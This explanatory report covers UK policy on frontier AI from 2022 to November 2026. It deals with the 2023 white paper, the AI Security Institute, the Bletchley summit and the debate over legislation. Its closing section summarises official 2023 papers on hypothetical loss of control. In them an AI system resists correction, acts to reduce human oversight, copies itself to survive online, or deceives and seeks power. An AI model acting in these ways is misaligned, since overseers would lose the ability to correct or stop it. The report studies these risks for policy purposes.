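# UK policy on frontier AI risk and the weight given to existential risk

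## The institutions, dates and terms behind UK policy on advanced AI

UK policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the decisions governments have made since 2022 about who should test the most capable AI systems, which regulators should oversee their use, and whether the companies that build them should be subject to a specific law. Some researchers, including people who build these systems, believe that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and ministers have also had to decide how seriously to take this view.

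By the end of November 2026, Parliament had passed no general Act on the development of AI. The UK had a state testing body, some official principles, promises from companies, and a good deal of older law on data protection, equality and product liability that also applies to AI.

### Terms

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on very broad data and that the developer or its customers can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. Frontier AI is a narrower term, which the UK government adopted in 2023 for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind in 2026, so anyone who wants to define the term in law has to choose a measure, such as the computing power used in training, and keep revising it.

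Existential risk means the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but never again decide what happens to them. A cyberattack that shut every hospital in the country for a month would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the country would recover. Loss of control means that people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. A company might lose control of a system for an afternoon and then get it back, so a loss of control would be existential only if it were irreversible and on a very large scale.

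A minister told the UK Parliament that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the state testing body, concentrates on "serious AI risks with security implications", giving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. A government can spend heavily on countering these risks without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

Official documents also move between guidance, voluntary commitments and statute, and readers who confuse them will think Britain has more rules than it has. Guidance sets out how a public body interprets existing law or what conduct it would like to see. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, updated its guidance on AI in March 2023, according to *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), an overview from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).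 Ignoring such guidance is not in itself illegal, but a firm that does so may well be breaking the underlying data protection statute.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to keep. AISI's access to new models before release depends on voluntary cooperation, which a company can withdraw. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, had withheld its latest model from the institute, which would not have broken any law. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says that when an opposition leader raised the report in the Commons, the Prime Minister agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help keep the country safer.

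A statute is an Act of Parliament, and its duties bind people whether or not they agreed to them. The nearest large example is the Online Safety Act 2023, which puts duties of care on social media networks and search engines. It covers some AI output, but Parliament wrote it for online services, not for developers of frontier models.

### How a policy becomes law

A government considering legislation often begins with a white paper, which sets out proposed policy. It may then hold a consultation, inviting views from companies, academics, charities and the public, and publish a response. Ministers can stop there, as they did with AI. The white paper of March 2023 proposed principles for existing regulators to apply. The response of February 2024 raised the possibility of legislation, but only once the government was "confident that it is the right thing to do", as quoted by the IAPP.

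If ministers want a law, they usually announce it in the King's Speech. The government writes this speech, which lists the bills ministers plan to introduce, and the monarch reads it at the opening of each session of Parliament. A government bill then goes through the same stages in the Commons and the Lords. At first reading, a House only receives the bill. Second reading is a debate on its principle, committee stage examines it clause by clause, and report stage and third reading allow final changes and a final vote. If the Houses disagree, they send amendments back and forth until one gives way. Royal assent turns the bill into an Act. A bill that has not completed this process by the end of the session normally lapses, unless Parliament agrees to carry it over.

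A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the present session began only in May 2026, and expects no new King's Speech before late 2027 at the earliest. Ministers may introduce a bill that the last speech left out, but to introduce an AI bill before the next one, they would have to fit it into a programme that the government has already settled.

Members of Parliament who are not ministers can also introduce bills, known as private members' bills. These seldom become law without government support, mainly because the Commons gives them priority on only thirteen Fridays in a session and opponents can talk until the time runs out. Two of them matter to the AI debate. In November 2023 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced a bill to create an AI regulator. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one to prohibit superintelligence. The term usually means AI that far exceeds human ability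 in nearly all intellectual work, but Sobel's bill defines it by the damage a system could do to the security of the UK. Bills like these put an idea into legal wording and require a minister to respond to it, but their introduction is not a sign that the law is about to change.

A member without government backing has a better chance with an amendment to a bill the government already wants than with a private member's bill, because ministers intend to pass the bill being amended. There have been several attempts to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government measure to toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Another commentary on Mondaq describes three amendments from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI, and one from Lord Birt that would set up a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government has so far rejected the single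 regulator.

Select committees are groups of MPs, peers or both that question witnesses and publish reports. They do not make law, and the government customarily replies to their reports but is free to reject their recommendations. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in a 2026 report. The Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the other Commons committees, questions the Prime Minister in person. Andy Burnham made his statement on human control of AI at one of its hearings on 30 November 2026.

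### From the 2022 policy paper to November 2026

| Date | Prime Minister | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Boris Johnson (Conservative) | The government publishes a policy paper that would leave AI to existing regulators |
| February 2023 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Sunak creates the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| March 2023 | Sunak | The government publishes its AI white paper |
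| November 2023 | Sunak | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit |
| November 2023 | Sunak | The government launches the AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | Sunak | Lord Holmes introduces his bill for an AI regulator |
| February 2024 | Sunak | The government responds to the white paper consultation and puts off legislation |
| July 2024 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Labour wins the general election |
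| July 2024 | Starmer | The King's Speech says the government will seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models |
| February 2025 | Starmer | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| May 2026 | Starmer | A new session of Parliament begins, with the promised AI bill still missing |
| 20 July 2026 | Andy Burnham (Labour) | Burnham takes office and gives the AI minister a place at Cabinet meetings |
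| 22 July 2026 | Burnham | The government publishes its plan to share out DSIT's functions |
| September 2026 | Burnham | The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill |
| 13 November 2026 | Burnham | Sobel's bill reaches the date set for its second reading |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham | Burnham says that humans must always retain control over AI systems |

Burnham succeeded Starmer without a general election. He inherited a parliamentary session already under way and a 2024 promise that his party had not kept.

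### Who holds the AI brief

The minister is Kanishka Narayan. Under Starmer he held a more junior post that covered AISI, semiconductors and online safety, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note on his promotion, *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists him as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, and adds that he "will attend Cabinet". The same list describes the Chief Whip as "a member of Cabinet" and the Minister for Women and Equalities as "a full member". Narayan has been promoted, but "Cabinet-level" here means that he attends Cabinet at a rank below the secretaries of state.

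He shares the AI brief with others. Burnham set up an AI Taskforce in July 2026 to direct the government's AI strategy. According to the UK government's press release announcing it, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan leads the taskforce and Lord Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chairs it. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, while Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. Burnham also chairs a Cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), an account of his appearance on 30 November. Online safety and the cyber bill have moved to the culture department. Outsiders may struggle to tell who would decide whether to bring forward an AI bill, though the arrangement suggests that it would be the Prime Minister.

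The government broke up DSIT, moving science and innovation to the business department, telecoms and online safety to the culture department, and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, a commentary from a defence think tank, describes this as abolishing the department. The UK government's official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, describes it more mildly as redistributing the department's functions. The July list of appointments contains no secretary of state for science and technology, and includes Liz Kendall, who had held that post, among those who left government. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, questioned the break-up, judging that DSIT "was a department that made sense" because it had brought related areas of policy together.

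Official pages disagree about which part of government AISI now belongs to. According to the fact sheet of 22 July, the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. According to the press release two days later, it moves to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body at the centre of government. When the institute's website carried *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the page's footer still placed the institute in DSIT.

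The footer is almost certainly out of date. The other two descriptions can both be true, since the new office combines "core Cabinet Office functions" with No. 10, the Prime Minister's own staff. The safest description is the one on the AI Security Institute's official government page, "AISI is part of the Cabinet Office". Whichever description is used, the institute has moved from a line department to the centre of government, closer to the Prime Minister, but the move has not given it any legal power over companies.

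### A testing body without the companies

Most countries that worry about frontier AI have neither the companies that build it nor much expertise in examining their models. The United States has the leading companies, and Britain is somewhere in between. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) observe in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that a few firms in the United States and China do most of the advanced development, and that it is unclear on what terms the UK will have access to what they build. Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, is in London, but its parent company is American. Because Britain has left the European Union, the EU's AI Act does not directly apply in the UK, so British ministers have had to choose their own course.

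The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described AISI at its foundation as the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest, and AISI has kept much of that lead. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Cavanaugh and Singer report that AISI was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models in 2026. They argue that such access serves both national security and growth, and that Britain should use its expertise and its specialised AI firms to bargain with Washington and Beijing.

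The argument is reasonable, but it depends on foreign companies continuing to give access to their models, and the report about Anthropic's later model shows how quickly one of them might withdraw it. A statute could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. It could not easily govern what a company trains and uses internally in California, and a company that disliked the terms could keep its product off the British market. Ministers considering binding rules have to weigh the added authority against the risk that companies would cooperate less.

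## Regulation by existing regulators: the light-touch approach of 2023

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government decided to regulate AI through Britain's existing regulators and laws. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the plan in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Others call the approach light-touch because it placed no new legal duty on anyone who builds or uses AI.

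Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, trace the reliance on existing regulators to 2018, when a House of Lords committee advised against a blanket AI law and the government agreed. The government reopened the question in its 2021 national AI strategy and deferred the decision to a later white paper. In July 2022 Boris Johnson's government published a policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, which proposed that existing regulators apply a set of principles without legal force, with a small coordinating layer above them. More than 130 organisations and individuals responded. According to the white paper's summary, they broadly liked the reliance on existing regulators but wanted much more central coordination, and some doubted that anyone could enforce the principles without legislation.

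Sir Patrick Vallance, who now chairs Andy Burnham's AI Taskforce, reviewed digital regulation for the Treasury, and the white paper relies on two of his warnings. He said the government had only a short time to create clear rules if Britain wanted to attract companies building foundational AI, but also that regulating AI too early could stifle innovation. To address both concerns, ministers set out principles quickly but held back on legislation. They also accepted his recommendation of a sandbox, a supervised scheme in which several regulators would help companies bring new AI products to market.

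### What the white paper proposed

The department declined to write a legal definition of AI, arguing that a rigid one would soon be out of date. Instead, it described AI systems as adaptive and autonomous. They are adaptive because they learn patterns that people often cannot easily see in the data, which makes their results hard to explain. Some also make decisions without a person's continuing control, and this autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible for the results.

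Regulators were to apply five principles to systems of this kind:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** Systems should work safely and reliably throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep looking for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI and, as far as the risk warrants it, how the system reaches its decisions.
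- **Fairness.** Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair results in a market.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

The principles draw on an earlier set from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Few people would object to any of them, but they had little legal effect. On redress, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that its initial approach would create no new rights or routes to a remedy. If an AI system rejected someone's loan application, for example, they could challenge the decision only if an existing law allowed it.

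Regulators were to look at how AI was used, and the government would not assign a risk level to a whole technology or sector. The white paper says that software that spots superficial scratches on machinery may be fairly harmless even in critical infrastructure, and that a chatbot sorting customer queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Regulators had also told the department that a proper risk assessment should count the benefits lost by not using AI, for example when a hospital goes without a tool that would have helped its patients.

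There would be no new AI regulator, because the department thought one would create "complexity and confusion" and probably clash with the expert bodies already in place. Central government would support those bodies by checking whether the framework worked, helping regulators apply the principles consistently, keeping a register of AI risks across the economy and scanning for new ones. It would also guide companies through the rules, inform the public and keep British practice compatible with that of other countries. Roberts and colleagues thought these functions sounded promising but noted that the government had disclosed little about their structure or resources.

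The department held one legal measure in reserve, a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. A regulator would have had to show that it had taken the principles into account, but could still have concluded that its sector needed no action. In the white paper, the department expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", but to drop the idea if monitoring showed that the principles worked without it. The duty would have bound only the regulators, and would have affected companies only through how regulators then chose to use their existing powers.

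### Foundation models and existential risk in the text

The white paper's main discussion of foundation models takes up seven of its 127 numbered paragraphs, plus a case study on large language models (the kind of foundation model behind ChatGPT) and three consultation questions. The department acknowledged that researchers did not agree on how foundation models worked, what risks they posed or what they could do. It concluded that specific regulatory action would be "premature" because it might stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. Elsewhere it argued that placing too much responsibility on foundation model developers, merely because others might use their models in many settings, would hamper innovation.

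The closest the white paper came to a legal duty on developers was a suggestion that officials could monitor how much computing power they used to train a model, because this is easier to measure than data or talent. Such monitoring "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". The department asked respondents for their views on measuring computing power but made no commitments.

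The white paper mentions existential risk in only one sentence, in a box explaining why the government needed a central team to assess risk. The sentence lists "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" alongside biosecurity as examples of high-impact, low-probability risks that the team would monitor. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people across almost all intellectual work. The department gave no estimate of the probability and no argument for calling it low. In the same box, it went on to explain that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating a certain amount of risk.

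The white paper's worked examples of harm are fake pornography, an AI assistant that recommends a dangerous activity, biased lending, household devices that record private conversations, disinformation, and cyberattacks that AI makes easier. These are serious harms, but none is existential. Ministers gave much more attention to the risk of extinction later in 2023.

### The argument for guidance first

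The white paper does not present its case as a formal argument, but its reasoning comes down to this:

1. How much harm an AI system does depends on what people use it for.
2. Existing regulators understand the uses in their own sectors better than a new AI regulator would.
3. Laws written early go out of date quickly and discourage investment.
4. Therefore the government should start with guidance, and legislate only if guidance proves inadequate.

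For much of AI, harm depends on use. Roberts and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the government, agree that a system making high-risk medical decisions needs closer scrutiny than one that helps to run a supply chain. They also warn that British policy is most likely to fail on general-purpose systems, which affect many sectors at once. The department itself supplied the best evidence for this worry when it observed that a defect in a foundation model could quickly spread to every product built on it. In that case the harm comes from the model, and even a company that uses the model carefully can pass on the fault. The government replied that its central risk team would watch language models closely and, if it found a gap, propose changes such as a wider remit for a regulator. This lets ministers learn about the problem, but nobody gains the power to deal with it until ministers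 act.

The sector regulators' work on AI was uneven. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees medical devices, had published a plan for AI in 2022. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had produced guidance on auditing AI and on explaining decisions made with it. In 2020 the ICO joined the competition and communications regulators in a forum to coordinate their digital work. The equalities regulator produced no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021, according to Roberts and colleagues. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found possible gaps in expertise or capacity at many regulators, and some regulators told it that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles.

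MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee shared the same worry and called in August 2023 for an analysis of gaps in the regulators' powers. The government agreed to one in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation. The main regulators assured the committee that they were "well-placed" to respond to AI in their sectors, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. But in May 2024 the committee called the £10 million that ministers had found for regulators "clearly insufficient", especially compared with the leading AI developers' UK revenues. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reports that the committee still supported the sectoral approach, but advised the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers fell short.

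That reading of the evidence seems right. A new regulator would have to compete for the same scarce specialists, so the shortage of expertise is a good argument for funding the existing regulators properly rather than creating another. The department did ask whether a shared team of AI experts would help. But regulators also said that they lacked legal power over some companies, and more money cannot solve that problem.

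The EU's AI Act was a useful example for the claim about early legislation. The European Commission had drafted it before language models became widely popular, and by spring 2023 European lawmakers were revising the draft to deal with them. Roberts and colleagues cite this as a point in favour of British flexibility, since such revisions would be much harder once the Act was law. The department was also worried about small companies, which make up almost 90% of the British AI sector and can least afford lawyers.

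Yet the white paper also reports that businesses had complained to the department that the lack of economy-wide AI rules left them uncertain, which reduced confidence and investment. The department described a fictional insurer that had delayed an AI product because it could not work out which of several legal regimes applied. It expected joint guidance from regulators to solve this problem. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future*, which offers its own proposals for AI governance, argued that the white paper's solutions neither removed the uncertainty nor managed the risks. The department's case for delaying legislation was weaker than it supposed, because it had shown that investors had reason to dislike having no law, even if they may dislike a bad law more.

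The cost argument also applies to some laws much more than others. A licensing scheme for every AI product would be expensive for a small firm, but the department also postponed a duty on regulators to consider five principles, which would cost the same firm very little, at least until a regulator acted on it.

The remaining conclusion is that guidance should come first. Its great advantage is that a regulator can change it without going to Parliament. But as Roberts and colleagues point out, guidance can only protect people as well as the legislation underneath it. Their example is the national guidance on how police forces can use live facial recognition in compliance with data protection and human rights law. Britain had no statute of that kind on the most capable models for guidance to interpret.

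A policy of starting with guidance needs a way to decide when guidance has failed. A few respondents to the 2022 paper had asked for defined thresholds at which the government would turn to legislation. The white paper set none, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to consult within a year of its publication on how to measure success and on any triggers for intervention it had identified. The department also argued that Parliament could always pass a targeted law quickly if the evidence showed it was needed. Parliament does have that power, but expecting it to act quickly looks optimistic three years later, as an AI bill promised in 2024 has still not appeared.

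### One model used for hiring, medicine and software

Suppose an American company releases a general-purpose language model and three British firms build on it. A recruitment agency uses it to shortlist job applicants, a health company uses it to suggest diagnoses, and a software firm uses it to write code for clients.

The recruitment agency is the easiest to match to regulators, because the white paper works through a similar case. If the tool marks women down, the agency may be breaking the Equality Act 2010, which is a matter for the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). Roberts and colleagues note that the Scottish Human Rights Commission also has a role in equality law in Scotland. The ICO can ask whether the agency has handled applicants' personal data fairly and whether a machine alone is making the decisions. The department expected the ICO and the EHRC to write joint guidance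 with the inspectorate for employment agencies, covering what the agency should tell applicants, how it should check for bias and how a rejected candidate could complain.

The diagnostic tool falls to the MHRA if it counts as a medical device, with the ICO again responsible for patients' data. Mondaq's *Broad Changes To MHRA Proposed Under UK Health Bill* describes amendments, still before Parliament in September 2026, that would allow ministers to create a licensing regime for devices. The MHRA could then license devices itself instead of relying on outside bodies to approve them. It would still be unclear who pays when the advice is wrong. The white paper lists unclear liability as a problem with automated triage, where a system may give its recommendations directly to a patient.

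Software is an awkward case because the white paper names no regulator for writing it, though it mentions several times that language models can write code. Which regulators get involved depends on where the code is used. If the client is a bank, financial regulation applies. The MHRA has an interest if the code runs inside a medical device, and the ICO has one if it leaks customers' details. Consumer law may help a member of the public who buys a faulty product, although the department was not sure that it gave the right protection for services based on AI. Code for an ordinary company's internal stock system may never come to any regulator's attention.

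Suppose the developer then updates its model, and the new version invents facts more often. The recruitment tool credits candidates with qualifications they do not have, the diagnostic tool misstates how two drugs interact, and the software firm's code relies on a security check that does not exist. The equalities regulator and the ICO see a problem in recruitment, the MHRA sees one in a device, and each can pursue the British firm involved. No regulator is responsible for asking the developer what changed or making it test the next version before release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded this when it wrote that language models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator".

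Data protection law is a partial exception. It covers personal data used in designing and training a system as well as in running it, so the ICO can question the developer about the personal data that went into the model. This power does not extend to whether the model is reliable or could help somebody attack a power grid.

Pressure from customers can help correct faults that they notice, but it does much less about dangerous abilities that they never use. A defender of the white paper could argue that a developer's customers will do the regulator's work, since they can complain, demand evidence of testing or switch suppliers. The department also wanted to encourage independent audits and technical standards, which would help them do so. But a recruitment agency has no reason to check whether its model can also help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the agency loses nothing if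 it can.

Use-level regulation attaches duties to what an organisation does with AI, while model-level regulation attaches them to the model and its developer, whatever anyone later does with it. The white paper proposed use-level regulation, with monitoring of the underlying models. That may well be enough for biased hiring software if regulators are competent. It offers little to anyone who takes existential risk seriously, because the 2023 framework gave no regulator responsibility for risks that belong to no particular sector, such as a system escaping human control.

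### What remains of the approach in 2026

Much of the structure is still in place. Britain has no AI regulator, and the law firm RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* (2026) says the country still prefers to leave oversight to each sector. The principles still lack statutory force. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer asked for them to be given it and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on AI and society, which had called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

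The sandbox has changed most. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology favoured a modest version, in which regulators would give companies tailored advice on complying with existing rules. By October 2025 ministers wanted to go further, and the department sought evidence in *AI Growth Lab* (2025) on an economy-wide sandbox that would make "targeted regulatory modifications" for AI products that existing rules held back. The King's Speech of May 2026 then announced a Regulating for Growth Bill to provide the necessary powers. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* records that the government also had medicines, autonomous shipping and defence technology in mind.

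The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses, explains how the powers would work. Ministers would identify a law that stands in the way of a new product, then legislate for a sandbox that temporarily changes or suspends it. Companies would apply to join, agree safeguards and test their products on real customers under supervision. The tests would have time limits, and officials could stop one if risks emerged. If the results were good, the government could ask Parliament to make the change permanent. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), a press release from September, promises that the powers will be ready for use in 2027.

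Supervised trials are a sensible way to find out what should replace laws that assume a human being where there may no longer be one, such as driver licensing rules in the case of self-driving cars. They also fit the 2023 approach, since they examine a particular product in a particular setting. The objection is that the new legal flexibility mainly loosens rules. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2023 that a growing emphasis on promoting innovation by weakening checks would undermine British AI governance. The 2026 bill would allow ministers to relax rules for AI products, and it would also strengthen regulators' existing duty to consider economic growth, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill*. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes the government's assurance that growth will not undermine core objectives such as safety.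 However, the government has not introduced the duty for regulators to consider the five AI principles, which ministers said in 2023 they expected to create.

The bill does not settle who should be responsible for the models themselves. MLex's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* found that the legislative programme of May 2026 left the wider questions of AI regulation unresolved. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The clearest break with the white paper came that same month in a different bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause the government had added to its proposals for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it broad discretion to inspect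 AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power would apply to developers regardless of which sector their customers work in.

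## How existential risk entered official language in 2023

The white paper, published on 29 March 2023, contained one sentence on existential risk. Over the next seven months, Rishi Sunak met the heads of three leading AI companies, his officials wrote papers on what frontier AI might do, and he invited other governments to a summit. At the end of that period, he gave a speech at the Royal Society in which he quoted a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

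The official wording for the danger changed several times along the way, moving between extinction, loss of control, catastrophic harm and misuse.

### Two public warnings and a meeting in Downing Street

News of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, broke on the day the white paper was published. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months so that laboratories and independent experts could agree on safety protocols. It added that if the laboratories did not pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

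The signatories worried mainly about speed. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* (2023), an announcement from Mila, the Canadian institute that Bengio founded, quotes their description of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. They warned of serious threats to society and humanity but did not say how likely the worst outcomes were. The British government, which had just called specific rules for foundation models premature, did not take up the idea of a moratorium.

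On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), their joint statement, records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The white paper had mentioned existential risk as one item on a list for a future monitoring team, but now the Prime Minister had referred to it in a joint statement with the companies whose products were in question.

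This was still only a list of topics for discussion, and the statement gave no view on how likely an existential threat was. Its remedies were modest. The companies were considering voluntary safety measures and agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with an initial £100 million. Sunak also used the statement to defend the white paper as a deliberately "agile response" to a fast-moving technology.

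Six days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that was much blunter. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and groups that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman and Hassabis among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field.

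The sentence ranks extinction from AI with nuclear war as something to work on, but it gives no estimate of probability, so a person could agree with it while thinking nuclear war far more likely. The Center's own headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", blurs the difference between priority and probability. The signatories also did not ask for any particular measure, so people who disagreed about a pause, or about whether to have new laws at all, could sign the same sentence.

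The Center's idea of the danger was also wider than the word "extinction" suggests. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists some of the Center's examples, including weapons, misinformation and systems that deceive people or seek power. Two others fit the second half of the definition of existential risk, in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects. In one, people hand over so many important tasks to machines that they can no longer govern themselves. In the other, AI gives a small group so much power that an oppressive system becomes permanent.

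Sunak shared the statement on Twitter with the comment, "The government is looking very carefully at this." According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he accepted that people were concerned about "existential risk" but said the technology could clearly bring massive benefits. Journalists quickly noticed that the warning fitted awkwardly with existing policy. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, contrasted it with a government that remained "keenly light touch".

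Ropes & Gray wrote in mid-2023 that Sunak was reportedly growing more worried and apparently leaning towards revising the white paper. He did not revise it. In June he announced that Britain would host an AI safety summit in the autumn, which opened a second line of policy alongside the white paper, whose approach stayed in place for everything else.

### Setting the summit's scope and guest list

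The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event dated 25 September, limited the summit to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as someone using AI to carry out a biological attack or cyberattack, or to interfere with a critical system. The other was loss of control, which officials described as risks from "advanced systems that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". This description is vague enough to cover anything from a badly behaved program to the end of human self-government, and it does not mention extinction.

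Officials chose these two harms because they considered them the most likely to appear first in the most capable models. They set aside misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, arguing that other bodies were already dealing with them. Abroad, this work was under way at the OECD, at the Council of Europe and in a G7 process that had begun in Hiroshima. At home, the UK government pointed to the work it had announced in the white paper.

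Critics thought this scope was too narrow, but it followed from the white paper, which had left no regulator responsible for an AI system escaping human control. However, this was a gap in British law, which an international meeting could not fill.

Definitions of "frontier AI" differed on whether they included existing models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that an industry body launched by four AI companies in July defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". No existing model met that definition, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the term kept current products out of regulation. The government's definition covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so it included the best models already on sale. Officials also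 included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as a model for bioengineering, but excluded less advanced foundation models. The taskforce added the term to its name that September.

The technology investor Matt Clifford and the former diplomat Jonathan Black led the talks with governments and companies beforehand as representatives of the Prime Minister. The plan was to keep the discussion focused by limiting the meeting to around 100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but about 150 came. Organisations without a place could contribute through workshops at bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and the public could ask Clifford and ministers questions on social media.

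The invitation to China was controversial. Sunak acknowledged that some people wanted to exclude China, but argued that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. The Chinese government sent a vice-minister of science and technology, and the United States sent its Vice President, Kamala Harris.

### The government's papers on likelihood

The government published three papers on 25 October, a week before the summit. One drew on intelligence assessments and covered only the period to 2025. According to the government's summary, the paper's concern was that generative AI would make existing threats more capable and attacks more effective. The other two deal with existential risk directly and contain the most careful official reasoning on it from that year.

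The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), described two ways people might lose control of AI. In the first, organisations gradually hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, then build so much around it that taking the decisions back becomes expensive or dangerous. This could happen without anyone intending it and, as with climate change, might be hard to stop even if many people saw it happening.

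In the second, an AI system itself acts to reduce human control. It would need both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals its developers never intended. Many goals are easier to achieve without human interference, so a system might resist correction even if nobody had designed it to seek power. Developers did not know how to rule out unintended goals, and the UK government called this an unsolved technical problem.

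Officials found early signs of the relevant abilities in AI systems, but no present danger. They cited an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that had a built-in opinion, and the participants' own views moved towards that opinion. Some AI agents could perform a few of the tasks involved in copying themselves and surviving on the internet, but none could do the whole thing. A catastrophe would also require an AI to gain control of something like military or financial systems. The discussion paper describes that risk as "hypothetical and hotly disputed", with many experts rating its likelihood very low and many others treating permanent loss of control as a real possibility.

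The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts for the third paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The paper concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts considered one highly unlikely. It described three routes to such a threat. A system could have the wrong goals, people could slowly become dependent on AI, or one company could pull so far ahead that its model ends up running several vital systems, which then all fail together.

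"Insufficient evidence to rule out" could describe a risk of one in ten or one in a million, so the phrase is almost useless to a minister deciding how much to spend. The lack of a number is understandable, since the same experts' forecasts for the first artificial general intelligence ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The papers still improved on the white paper, which had called the risk low-probability without giving a reason. Officials now set out what would have to happen first, including the development of a system that could avoid being switched off, and researchers can look for evidence of each step.

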